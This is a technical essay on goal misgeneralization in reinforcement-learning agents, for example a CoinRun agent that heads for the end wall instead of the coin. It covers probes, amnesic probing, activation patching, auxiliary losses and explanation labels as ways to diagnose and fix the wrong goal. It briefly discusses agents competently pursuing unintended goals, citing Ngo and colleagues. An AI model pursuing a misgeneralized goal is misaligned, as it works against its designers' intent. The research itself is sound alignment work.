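Like a label head, a probe can succeed by detecting the wall instead of the coin unless the coin's position varies. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, found a similar problem with a robot controller that receives camera images and a written instruction. A linear probe on its activations predicted how much of the task remained with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). When they changed the instruction, for example from moving a pear to moving an apple, but kept the images the same, the probe's predictions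 hardly changed, although the robot had made no progress on the new task. The probe was probably using only the images. They trained another probe, at a later layer, on data that included swapped instructions. It responded to the change, but its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33.

A powerful probe may also learn the task itself instead of finding an answer that the network has already computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. The network has no reason to encode these labels, so the probe can get them right only by memorizing them. They define

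selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units left that accuracy almost unchanged at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6 points. In CoinRun, a designer could assign a random "coin position" to each combination of background and ground colour and check how well the probe learns those labels.

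A simple probe has the opposite weakness, since a linear probe can miss information that is present in a non-linear form (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). Arghal and colleagues report such a case from when they had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate text-based grid worlds. A probe with a hidden layer identified the contents of 75.7% of the cells in 11-by-11 grids from the model's activations, while a linear probe identified 39.1%. They conclude that the model encodes the grid non-linearly.

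The gap is weaker evidence for that than it seems. Their probes received the activations h together with the coordinates (x, y) of the cell in question. A linear probe's score for "the goal is here" then has the form

u·h + v₁x + v₂y + k

and the difference between the scores of two cells doesn't depend on h. This probe would rank the cells in the same order for every grid, so it couldn't locate the goal even if the model encoded the goal's coordinates in a perfectly linear way. A linear probe that predicts the goal's coordinates from h alone would be a fairer test.

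Probes also need a baseline, and the right one depends on the question. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square, they used probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes on the agent's activations did far better than baseline probes on the raw board, so the agent had computed something about its own future moves that is hard to read from the board.

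In a small experiment with an agent trained on Craftax, a 2D survival game similar to Minecraft, the same comparison gave the opposite result. Linear probes on the agent's activations predicted its likely goals accurately, but probes on the raw observation did about as well, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the next sensible step obvious. Adding the probes' directions to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals, but its goals did change when it was given a small share of the weights from copies fine-tuned on other rewards, in some cases only 500 out of 5 million. So an agent's goals can be changed even if probes find no more information about them in its activations than in the observation.

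An untrained copy of the agent and an agent trained with coins in random places would be better baselines for the coin's position than the raw screen, where the coin is visible. If the original agent's features predict the coin's position no better than the untrained copy's and far worse than the other agent's, its training gave it little information about the coin.

### Why readable information may go unused

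Even if the probe succeeds under all these controls, the action head may not use the information about the coin. A network can compute something for one purpose and leave traces of it where no later computation depends on them.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by removing the information. They train a linear probe, find the direction w that it relies on, and delete that direction from the activations:

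h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

After deleting the directions a linear probe uses to predict the label, researchers train a new probe on what is left and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. If the network's output gets worse, the network may have been using the deleted information. Since any damage to the activations can make the output worse, the researchers also delete the same number of random directions for comparison.

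They applied this to BERT, a language model that predicts words and was right about 94% of the time before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

When BERT could see the words in its input, probes could tell whether a word started a phrase, but deleting that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Across six properties in this setting, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. When BERT had to predict hidden words, deleting the phrase-boundary information lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point, so it may have used that information slightly.

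The random comparison matters because removal can be imprecise. Removing detailed part-of-speech information deleted 585 directions, and deleting that many at random was enough to cut accuracy to 56.5%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) later checked this removal method against random deletions, which did more damage in two of three cases. Mean projection and LEACE, which are more precise, passed the same check.

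Activation interventions can replace information instead of deleting it, as Mini and colleagues did in the maze. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did the same with a network that counts shapes in an image. In its final layers, a linear probe could read the total count from the activations at a shape's location with over 90% accuracy. But replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse at the same locations, yet replacing the activations there could change the answer from 1 to 2. A designer who picks the layer with the best probe score may therefore pick one where the probed activations no longer affect the output.

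The Sokoban study has the clearest positive result. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution and tried to make the agent choose the long one, which it normally avoids. To make it plan a particular move, they added the probe's direction for that move to the activations at the relevant square. At the last of the agent's three layers, edits to the agent's own planned route succeeded in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random directions of similar size. Edits to a box's planned route succeeded in 80.6%, compared with 4.1%. The agent therefore uses these representations, but both solutions reach the same goal. The edits changed how the agent solved a level, and the experiment did not test whether similar edits could change what it is trying to achieve.

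A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to make their robot controller act as if it were further along in its task by adding the progress direction at the first layer of its language model. The robot's actions didn't move towards those of the later stage, but probes in the subsequent layers didn't detect more progress either. The edit seems to have disappeared before it reached the part of the network that chooses actions. A designer should therefore use probes in later layers to check that an edit lasts before concluding that the agent ignores the feature.

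Information may also be in several places at once. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-OSS-20B with activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different position. This changed the model's choice of action only when they replaced activations at all layers together, and only at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. Editing a single layer at the points where their probes had worked had no effect. The accuracy of the decoded maps also depended on when the activations were read, falling from about 75% before the model's written reasoning to 60% after it.

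Their study also suggests that an agent can have a concept but represent it inaccurately, which differs from lacking the concept or not using it. The decoded maps placed the agent and the goal in roughly the right area, but often a cell or two off. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. Some of the errors in the maps may come from the probe, because overall the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one. Still, an agent that heads for the wrong cell because it has misplaced the goal doesn't have the wrong goal, and better position labels might help it.

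Poor knowledge of the map is a less likely explanation for the same model's errors in other tests. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. More accurate information about the goal's position would probably not stop the model from moving towards the key.

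### Choosing a remedy

For CoinRun, the possible results suggest different first steps:

| Probe for the coin's position | Effect of replacing the coin information | Likely fault | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better than an untrained network | Nothing to replace | The coin is missing from the layers tested | Train the encoder to represent the coin |
| Accurate | Little change in moves, although the edit lasts | The action head gives the coin little weight | Retrain the action head on separating levels, or restrict its use of the wall |
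| Accurate | Moves change on some levels only | The agent uses the coin, but the wall often outweighs it | Retrain on the levels where the wall wins |
| Roughly right but often off | Moves follow the wrong position | The agent misplaces the coin | Add more precise position labels |

Most of these tests don't require a playable level. Probing needs only pictures with the coin in different places and a label for each. Replacing activations needs only pairs of such pictures, because the designer can compare the agent's preferred move in a single frame, as Mini and colleagues did at the forks in their mazes. Retraining the action head, the simplest fix for an ignored coin, also requires rewards or correct moves for those situations, so a designer who has only labelled pictures can locate the fault but may be unable to fix it this way.

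## How an auxiliary loss can change the goal when the reward stays the same

The reward doesn't determine how the action head splits its weight between the coin and the end wall, but gradient descent still produces one particular split. That split depends on how strongly the representation encodes each feature, which an auxiliary loss can change while the reward stays the same.

### A worked example with two features

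Let s be the direction of the coin and p the direction of the end wall, each +1 for right and −1 for left. Suppose the representation consists of two numbers:

h = (a₁s, a₂p)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the strengths with which the encoder represents the two features. The action head computes

f = w₁a₁s + w₂a₂p

and should output +1 when the coin is to the right and −1 when it is to the left. In training s always equals p, so the head is correct on every level as long as w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ = 1.

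Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. Gradient descent from w₁ = w₂ = 0 finds the pair with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squares. On every training level, h is either (a₁, a₂) or (−a₁, −a₂), so each update moves the weights along the same line. They stay in the ratio a₁ : a₂ and stop at

w₁ = a₁ / (a₁² + a₂²) and w₂ = a₂ / (a₁² + a₂²)

The coin's share of the output is therefore

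w₁a₁ = a₁² / (a₁² + a₂²)

The strengths are squared because a more strongly encoded feature gains weight faster, and each unit of that weight also has more effect on the output.

| | a₁ | a₂ | Coin's share | Output in training (s = p = +1) | Output at test (s = +1, p = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 1 | 3 | 10% | +1 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 |
| Auxiliary loss raises a₁ | 6 | 3 | 80% | +1 | 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 |

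Both agents earn full reward in training. When tested with the coin to the right and the wall to the left, the first agent goes to the wall and the second goes to the coin. The switch happens when a₁ exceeds a₂.

Learning from reward instead of from correct answers gives the same result. If f sets the probability of moving right and the agent learns by policy gradient, every update is still a multiple of (a₁, a₂), so the ratio between the weights is the same.

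### Where real agents differ from the example

The example assumes plain gradient descent on a linear head that starts at zero, an encoder that stays fixed while the head learns, and a coin and wall that always appear together. Most of these assumptions don't hold in deep reinforcement learning.

Many agents train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales updates so all weights change at similar rates. The two weights would then grow equally fast, and the coin's share would be a₁/(a₁ + a₂). Raising a₁ from 1 to 6 would increase the coin's share from 25% to 67%, a smaller change but still enough to reverse the agent's direction at test.

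Fixed features are a good approximation only for extremely wide networks. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) describes how such networks learn in terms of a kernel, a function that measures how much training on one input changes the output for another. The network learns fastest along the kernel's strongest directions. In the example, the kernel for two inputs (s, p) and (s′, p′) is a₁²ss′ + a₂²pp′, which contains the same squared strengths.

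An ordinary agent's encoder keeps changing during training, which can weaken features that the task doesn't require. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on objects whose colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly. The networks mostly learned colour, and in some layers shape became harder to decode than before training. If a designer switches off an auxiliary loss early, its effect might therefore weaken as reward training continues.

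The assumption that s always equals p matters most. If a few training levels separate the coin from the wall, a linear head that trains for long enough puts all its weight on the coin, however weakly the encoder represents it. The strength of the representation matters more in nonlinear networks. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) compared networks with the statistically best classifier on tasks with two imperfect features. Linear networks relied on the two features in roughly the same proportions as the best classifier. Adding a single nonlinear hidden layer biased the network towards the more strongly encoded feature, and greater depth increased the bias. So in a deep agent, how strongly the coin is represented may matter even if training levels occasionally distinguish the goals.

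### Why an easy feature crowds out a harder one

In the example, learning stops when the output reaches 1, because no error is left to increase the coin's weight. The wall contributes 0.9 of that output. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, study this effect in networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. They say one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The coin's share of the output falls in the same way, from 10% to 2% when a₂ rises from 3 to 7 with a₁ = 1.

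One illustration of the problem is a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network that has learned to follow the arrows makes no errors on the book, so learning chess would not reduce its training error. An auxiliary loss can change this because its error doesn't vanish when the network's moves become correct. A network that must also predict which pieces are under attack has to learn something about chess, even if its choice of move still depends on the arrow.

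Pezeshki and colleagues' own remedy needs no extra labels. It penalizes large outputs, so the easy feature can't make the network extremely confident. They tested it on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 80–90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test images and the penalty gave 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. They tuned all the methods on the test condition, which inflates the accuracies. The penalty also depends on training data in which the features sometimes disagree. It would do nothing in the two-feature example, because every update would still lie along the same line.

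Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues explain why a network relies on one feature more than another by distinguishing a feature's predictivity, how often it gives the right label, from its availability, how easily the network can extract it. In one of their tasks, the colour of a circle and the colour of a square both predicted the label. The network relied more on the colour of the larger shape, and if the circle was large enough, it relied more on the circle's colour even when the square's was more predictive. This fits CoinRun, where the coin covers far fewer pixels than the end of the level, although nobody seems to have tested whether a bigger coin would change the agent's goal.

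Availability also depends on how much computation a feature requires. Hermann and Lampinen gave networks 32 binary inputs containing an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and a hard one that requires combining inputs nonlinearly. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label 80% of the time and the hard one matched it 90% of the time. How well each feature could be decoded from an untrained network predicted this preference. This suggests a quick check for agents, which is to compare how well a probe can decode the coin and the wall before training. There is still no general measure of availability because researchers don't agree on what makes a feature simple, as *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes.

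The same bias appears in language models that learn from reward. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on an earlier finding that, in supervised fine-tuning, a feature's influence on a model's decisions depends both on how easily it can be extracted after pretraining and on the evidence for it in the fine-tuning data.

More data can overcome the bias toward simple features only if the more complex feature predicts better. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and the data it fails to explain. As data accumulates, a complex feature replaces a simple shortcut once its better predictions shorten the description of the data by more than its extra complexity lengthens the description of the rule. Under confounded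 training, the complex feature never predicts better, so more data does not favor it. An auxiliary label reduces the extra complexity instead, because a network that must represent the coin anyway already has most of what it needs to use the coin.

### How much a label can strengthen a feature

The worked example assumed that an auxiliary loss raises a₁ to 6, but an ordinary label head may raise it far less. Suppose the label head predicts the coin's direction as u·a₁s, with u starting at zero. Its predictions are perfect once u·a₁ = 1, which can happen with a small a₁ and a large u or with a large a₁ and a small u. If gradient descent trains both in small steps, a₁² − u² stays at its starting value of 1, so training ends with a₁ ≈ 1.27 and u ≈ 0.79.

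An action head trained on this representation gives the coin a share of 15%, up from 10%, and the agent still runs to the wall. With a larger λ, training would reach the same values sooner. If the designer instead fixes u at 1/6, the label loss reaches zero only when a₁ = 6. Restricting the label head may therefore matter more than the weight of the auxiliary loss, at least in this simple case.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes a similar problem in real networks trained to output an easy and a hard feature separately. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Its dominance even grew while the networks were learning the hard feature. So a label head could locate the coin without error while the wall is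 still represented much more strongly.

### Three conditions for changing the goal

For the label to change the agent's goal, the action head must take input from the layer that the label trains. Suppose the label strengthens a third number, a₃s, that the action head never receives. However large a₃ becomes, the coin's share stays at 10%. Something similar can happen if the label head has several layers of its own, because those layers can learn to find the coin while the shared layers barely change. The designer will then see accurate labels but no change in the agent.

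Supervision must also come before the action head has settled on the proxy. Suppose the head first trains to completion with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 3, which gives w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. An auxiliary loss then raises a₁ to 6. The output on training levels jumps from 1 to 1.5, and reward training corrects it by reducing both weights along the line (6, 3). They end at about 0.033 and 0.267:

- the coin contributes 6 × 0.033 = 0.2
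- the wall contributes 3 × 0.267 = 0.8
- the output on the test level is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6

The same representation would have given the coin an 80% share if the label had come first. If a₁ rises gradually while the head keeps adjusting, the share ends at about 28%, which is still too low. Resetting the action head to zero and retraining it would restore the 80% share. A designer who adds supervision late should therefore probably reset the head too.

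The order of training affects representations too. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature before introducing the easy one, the easy feature still dominated, but by less. *Representation biases* (2025) likewise concludes that networks tend to favour the features they learn first, but that order doesn't explain the whole difference.

Finally, the label must differ from the proxy somewhere in the label head's training data, or the label head can predict the label from the wall instead of the coin. Suppose the label head can read both a₁s and a₂p and learns only from pictures where the coin is at the end of the level. The label loss then strengthens both features by the same factor, and the coin's share stays at 10%. If the wall's direction is unrelated to the coin's in the labelled pictures, only a₁ grows.

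This condition is harder to meet when the network's features differ from the designer's. In the maze with the yellow line, the obvious features were colour and shape, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the objects also differed in visibility. Shrinking the original game's images for the agent made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. After Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects to remove this difference, their first agent still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

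Yellow appears in both the red and green channels of an image, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either. On plain black backgrounds, 100 agents trained on yellow lines split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one. This preference explained 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line. Labelling shapes only in pictures of yellow objects would leave the choice of channel open, so it would be better to label lines and gems in several colours.

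Individual agents can also depart from the general pattern. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one remained highly capable while strongly preferring a white gem to a yellow line. A method that raises the intended feature's share on average could still leave an occasional agent with the wrong goal.

### How earlier goals affect later ones

Brown and Young provide the closest test of these ideas in reinforcement learning. They trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, chosen from 12 combinations. Twelve agents had one stage of training, and 96 had a second stage with another goal. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. More agents trained with a distractor object in the maze, bringing the total to 298. Brown and Young then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes that had never appeared in training. Excluding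 near ties, the single score per object mentioned earlier predicted the agents' choices in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

Agents generally preferred shape over colour. The cross was the most influential feature and black the least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature earned reward in the second stage.

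Existing preferences also limited new ones. Agents that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but they valued the cross shape much less than agents trained only on a red cross. This resembles gradient starvation, in that an agent that already pursues red objects earns reward from the start of the second stage and has little reason to learn about crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

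Brown and Young explain these results with a model that assigns a value to each object and simulates how training changes it. Ten hidden variables, w, start at a common value and change in whatever direction would earn more reward. A matrix S, fitted to the agents' choices, determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature. If g lists the features of the training goal and φ those of another object, and w starts at zero, training gives that object the value

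V(φ) = (1/τ) · (φ·SSᵀg) / ‖Sᵀg‖²

where τ controls how reliably the agent pursues its goal. When S is diagonal, so that training on one feature doesn't affect the value of others, the formula divides the goal's value between its features in proportion to their squared strengths. This is the same rule as in the two-feature example. The fitted squared strengths were 8.88 for the cross and 4.52 for red, so the cross accounts for about two thirds of the value of a red cross.

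With 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, the model predicted the preferred object in about 88% of pairs. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.204 for a version that used only the last stage of training and 0.368 for assigning equal probability to every outcome. A version that used both stages but ignored their order had an error of 0.153. Including an agent's earlier goals therefore improved the predictions a great deal, while including the order of the stages made little difference overall.

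The study supports the idea that a feature's strength and the agent's training history determine which goal the agent carries into new situations. It doesn't show that a designer can control those strengths, because its agents, unlike those in the odd-one-out experiments with explanations, had no auxiliary loss. The study also inferred the strengths from the agents' choices rather than measuring their activations. It ran each sequence of goals only once, in a single type of network, so the ranking of cross above red may not apply to other agents.

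### Better skills and the wrong goal

Supervision that improves an agent's representations could still make its behavior worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that estimates the reward for each outcome. Improving the first model should make the agent more competent, but if the second systematically overvalues the wrong outcomes, the agent will pursue them more effectively. In that case, methods that usually help agents generalize could be useless or harmful.

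In the earlier CoinRun calculation, the label head made the agent die less often without changing its goal, so the number of runs in which it reached the end without the coin rose from 550 to 615.

The objection applies most clearly to labels that help with either goal, such as the positions of walls and enemies. If the labelled pictures separate the coin from the end of the level, an agent heading for the end has no use for the coin's position, so representing it more strongly should do little to help the agent pursue the proxy. Ngo and colleagues' argument still matters for this label, because training the encoder to find the coin may also improve its general perception of the level. The agent would then get better at reaching the end even if its action head still ignored the coin.

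## Training the agent to predict the intended feature

The most direct way to strengthen a feature is to make the agent predict it. In their odd-one-out study, Lampinen and colleagues did this while the features were confounded in training, then tested the agents with the features separated. The study therefore comes closer than any other experiment discussed here to showing that an auxiliary loss can change a goal, but its design doesn't establish exactly what the agents learned from the labels.

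### The odd-one-out experiment

In the basic game, four objects lie in a room, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for choosing the object that is unique in some respect. In the 2D version, the room is a 9-by-9 grid, and the objects vary in colour (19 options), shape (11), texture (6) and type of position (4), such as in a corner or against a wall. One object is unique along one of these dimensions, while features come in pairs along the others, for instance two triangles and two pentagons. The agent therefore has to consider all four objects to find the odd one out.

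The agent looks roughly like this:

```
image → encoder ─┐
                 ├→ memory ─┬→ policy head      → next move
last reward ─────┘          ├→ value head       → expected future reward
                            ├→ image head       → redrawn image
                            └→ explanation head → short sentence
```

The explanation head is a small recurrent network that produces one word after another. It learns from two kinds of sentence, which the game generates automatically:

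- A property explanation describes the object next to the agent, for example "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner".
- A reward explanation follows the agent's choice and gives the reason for the outcome, for example "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". After a wrong choice, it lists the features that the chosen object shares with others.

The auxiliary loss is the error in predicting these sentences, summed over the words. Lampinen and colleagues weighted it by λ = 0.033 in most experiments, which made it about as large as the reinforcement learning losses early in training. The agents receive no sentences as input.

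In the confounded training levels, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, and the other three objects shared the same features. Each agent learned either explanations of a single feature or no explanations. At test, three objects each had one unique feature and the fourth had none.

| Feature | Chosen by agents without explanations | Chosen by agents that learned to explain this feature |
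|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

With three seeds per condition, the standard deviation between seeds was at most 7.6 points without explanations and 2.9 points with them, so the differences for shape and texture far exceed the variation between runs. The agents without explanations also kept their skills. Their three figures add up to 95%, so they almost always went to an object that was unique in some way.

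All the agents trained on the same kind of levels, none of which separated the features, so the benefit can't come from extra levels that did. In the 2D game, an episode continues for a few steps after each choice to give the agent time to learn from the reward explanation, and agents without explanations got these extra steps too.

### Why the setting suited this method

The labels in this experiment could separate colour from shape, although the reward couldn't. An object with a unique colour always had a unique shape too, but the colours and shapes varied independently. A red object could be a triangle in one episode and a square in the next, so a head trained to predict the colour can't rely on shape. Lampinen and colleagues mention this independence only in a footnote, but the result may depend on it.

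CoinRun doesn't offer the same advantage, because the coin is next to the end wall in every training level. A designer could vary the coin's colour between levels and train the label head to predict it. The encoder would then have to process the coin, but it could still learn to check the colour of whatever is just in front of the wall and fail to detect a coin anywhere else. The designer would probably still need some labelled pictures with the coin in other places.

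The experiment also fits the other two conditions from the linear account of how an auxiliary loss changes a goal. The labels train a layer that the policy uses, because the policy head and the explanation head both take the memory's output as input. In the basic 2D game, the explanation loss fell substantially before the agents mastered the task, which suggests that the supervision had its effect before the policy settled, but Lampinen and colleagues didn't report this timing for the confounded experiment.

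### What the ablations rule out

Most of the study concerns how well agents learn the ordinary game, in which the reward does determine the right answer. Agents with explanations chose correctly 91.3% of the time in 2D and 92.7% in 3D, compared with 61.9% and 29.5% for agents without them. Random choice among the four objects would be correct 25% of the time. The 2D agents without explanations solved the levels that depended on position and some that depended on colour, but mostly failed to learn shape and texture.

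In a harder version of the game, the agent had to experiment to find out which dimension determined the reward. Each episode had four trials, and the same dimension mattered in all of them. In the first three, the agent could use a "magic wand" to change one object's colour, shape or texture, then choose an object and see whether it earned a reward. In the fourth, it had no wand and had to use the right dimension to choose an object. Agents trained with explanations solved 90.5% of the hard levels, compared with 24.6% for agents trained without them.

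Lampinen and colleagues varied the auxiliary task to find out which parts of it mattered:

| Auxiliary task or input | Effect on learning |
|---|---|
| Redrawing the image, without explanations | Not enough to learn the full 2D game |
| Explanations, without redrawing the image | About as good as both together |
| Explanations drawn at random from all possible ones | No benefit |
| Sentences that fit the room but not the agent's behaviour | Slower learning in the basic game, none in the experimentation game |
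| Explanations as an input instead of a target | No benefit |
| Explanations as both input and target | Worse than as a target alone |
| Property explanations only | Enough in 2D, about as good as both types in 3D, useless in the hard experimentation levels |
| Reward explanations only | Enough in 2D, some benefit in 3D, partial learning in the hard experimentation levels |

Many of these comparisons used only two or three seeds per condition, so the small differences are uncertain, but the large ones are informative. If predicting any structured text helped, for instance by reducing overfitting, random explanations should have helped too, and they did not.

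Redrawing the image is a generic auxiliary task, chosen without regard to the goal. It requires far more information than a sentence does, including every object's shape and texture, yet agents trained on it didn't use shape and texture. One reason may be that the loss is averaged over all 99 by 99 pixels, and each object occupies a 9-by-9 square, less than 1% of the image. The plain background is easy to redraw, however, so much of the remaining error probably comes from the objects. A more basic reason is that the loss doesn't reward favouring shape over colour or comparing one object with another. The standard 2D agents were all trained with this loss, so the agents in the confounded experiment presumably preferred colour despite it.

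Explanations given as an input probably failed because the network could ignore them. When the agent also had to predict them, it could copy the sentence from the input to the output without learning anything about the objects. For privileged information in general, it matters whether the network is given the information as an input or has to infer it as a label.

The researchers also tried teaching the features through rewards. In half of the episodes, the agent received an instruction such as "red" and earned a reward for choosing the matching object. This barely helped with the odd-one-out game, even when each task had its own policy head. This result is somewhat surprising if the agents mainly lacked good representations of shape and texture, since following such instructions also requires those features. But a network could learn to detect a feature only when an instruction names it,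 without changing how it processes the main game.

None of these ablations included the confounded test. They show what helps an agent learn a difficult game, but it's still an assumption that the same factors determine which of several equally rewarded features it will follow.

Later work on language models gives another reason to include meaningless labels as a control. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained language-model agents with an auxiliary prediction loss and compared them with agents that predicted shuffled text or random tokens. Its full title states that "the channel, not the content, decides what works". If so, the meaning of the labels matters less for those agents than it did in the odd-one-out game, where random explanations were useless. Without this control, a designer could easily credit the labels' meaning with a benefit that any extra prediction task would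 have produced.

### Whether the labels specify the goal

The sentence "Correct because it is uniquely red" seems to tell the agent which feature earned the reward, which the confounded reward leaves open. If so, the experiment shows that agents pursue the intended goal when their training data states it, which would be much less interesting than showing that strengthening a feature changes their goal. According to the appendix, the confounded experiment used both property and reward explanations, each restricted to one dimension. The appendix doesn't report separate results for either type.

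The objection is weaker than it looks, because these agents began with no knowledge of language. For them "because" and "uniquely" are arbitrary tokens, and a sentence can influence the policy only through what the network has to compute in order to predict it. In the confounded game, that is surprisingly little. Suppose the explanations mention only colour:

- After a correct choice, the target would be something like "Correct because it is uniquely red".
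- After a wrong choice, it would be something like "Incorrect because other objects are red".

The first word of a reward explanation depends on whether the agent has just received a reward, and the agent's memory gets the last reward as an input. The colour word depends on the chosen object's colour, and the remaining words follow from the first. An agent could therefore predict every reward explanation perfectly from the reward and the chosen object's colour, without checking whether that colour is unique. The property explanations require the same colour information.

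Reward explanations could still have a special effect. They train the network to represent the colour when a reward arrives, just as the value head learns what the reward was worth. Training may then connect colour to reward more strongly than the loss requires. This objection would be stronger for a language model that already understands "because", since it could learn more directly from the explanation's meaning.

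In the ablations on the ordinary games, property explanations alone were enough in 2D and 3D, so labels that never refer to success can change what an agent learns. But in the hard experimentation levels, property explanations alone did not help, and reward explanations were necessary. However, those reward explanations also identified the dimension that mattered in the current episode. The explanations in the confounded game didn't have to do this because the relevant dimension never changed.

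Repeating the confounded test with different combinations of labels would help to settle the question. If shape is the intended feature, the two readings predict different choices:

| Training labels | If strengthening a feature is enough | If the reward explanations are essential |
|---|---|---|
| Property explanations about shape, no reward explanations | Shape | Mostly colour |
| Property explanations about all three features, reward explanations about shape | Little preference for shape | Shape |
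| Property explanations about colour, reward explanations about shape | Mostly colour | Shape |
| Property explanations about shape, only in episodes without rewards | Shape | Mostly colour |

A fair comparison would need equal amounts of supervision from property and reward explanations. An agent gets a property explanation whenever it stands next to an object before choosing, but gets reward explanations only during the few steps after its choice. If agents followed the reward explanations only because those contributed more to the loss, the result would be weak evidence that their meaning mattered. Each condition would also need more than three seeds, and a version with randomly chosen shape words would serve as the placebo.

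Reward explanations are harder to produce than property labels, because the labeler must judge why a choice was right rather than just name what is in a picture. A designer who turned to representation supervision because the reward was unreliable may not be able to supply such explanations. With either kind of label, the designer decides which feature to label, so the labels always carry some information about the intended goal.

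Nasir and colleagues, who follow Lampinen and colleagues in using language as the auxiliary target, also mix statements about the goal with plain facts.

Changes in an agent's behaviour can also change its explanations. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), researchers trained a language model to explain its answers to one set of questions. They also trained it to answer nonsense questions about fictitious subjects, without training it to explain those answers. The model then correctly explained its behaviour on the nonsense questions 90.5% of the time, and on similar unseen questions 79.8% of the time. A model that never trained on the nonsense questions could explain the first model's answers only at chance level. Because explanations can follow a change in behaviour, a match between the two is weak evidence that training on explanations caused the behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues' experiment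 avoids this problem because the researchers decided which feature each agent would explain, and agents trained to explain different features then made different choices.

### Different descriptions of the same thing

The form of a label may also affect what an agent learns, even when two labels describe the same situation. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, with a game on a 4-by-4 board of hidden red and white tiles. The agent uncovers tiles one at a time, gaining a point for each red tile and losing one for each white tile, with a bonus for the last red one. An agent that recognizes a pattern in the red tiles, such as a line or a letter, can guess where the remaining ones are.

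To make one set of boards, a person guessed the colour of a covered tile, assuming that a very simple rule had produced the board. The next person saw the result with a different tile covered, and over many such steps the boards came to reflect what people find simple. For the other set, a neural network that had learned the statistics of the human boards made the guesses. The two sets had similar numbers of red tiles, but the machine-made boards contained fewer recognizable patterns.

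Kumar and colleagues trained all their agents on human-made boards and tested them on new human-made and machine-made boards. The ordinary agent did better on the machine-made boards, although it had never trained on any, whereas people do better on the human-made ones. This suggests that the agent relied on tile statistics instead of the patterns people notice. Other agents also learned to predict a numerical summary of the full board, which they could see only in part, with the squared error of the prediction as an auxiliary loss.

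| What the agent learned to predict | Boards on which it did better |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Machine-made |
| The exact tiles | No significant difference |
| A template listing each red tile's row and column | Machine-made |
| Descriptions written by people | Human-made |
| Programs that draw the board from basic commands | No significant difference |
| Programs that can reuse learned subroutines | Human-made |

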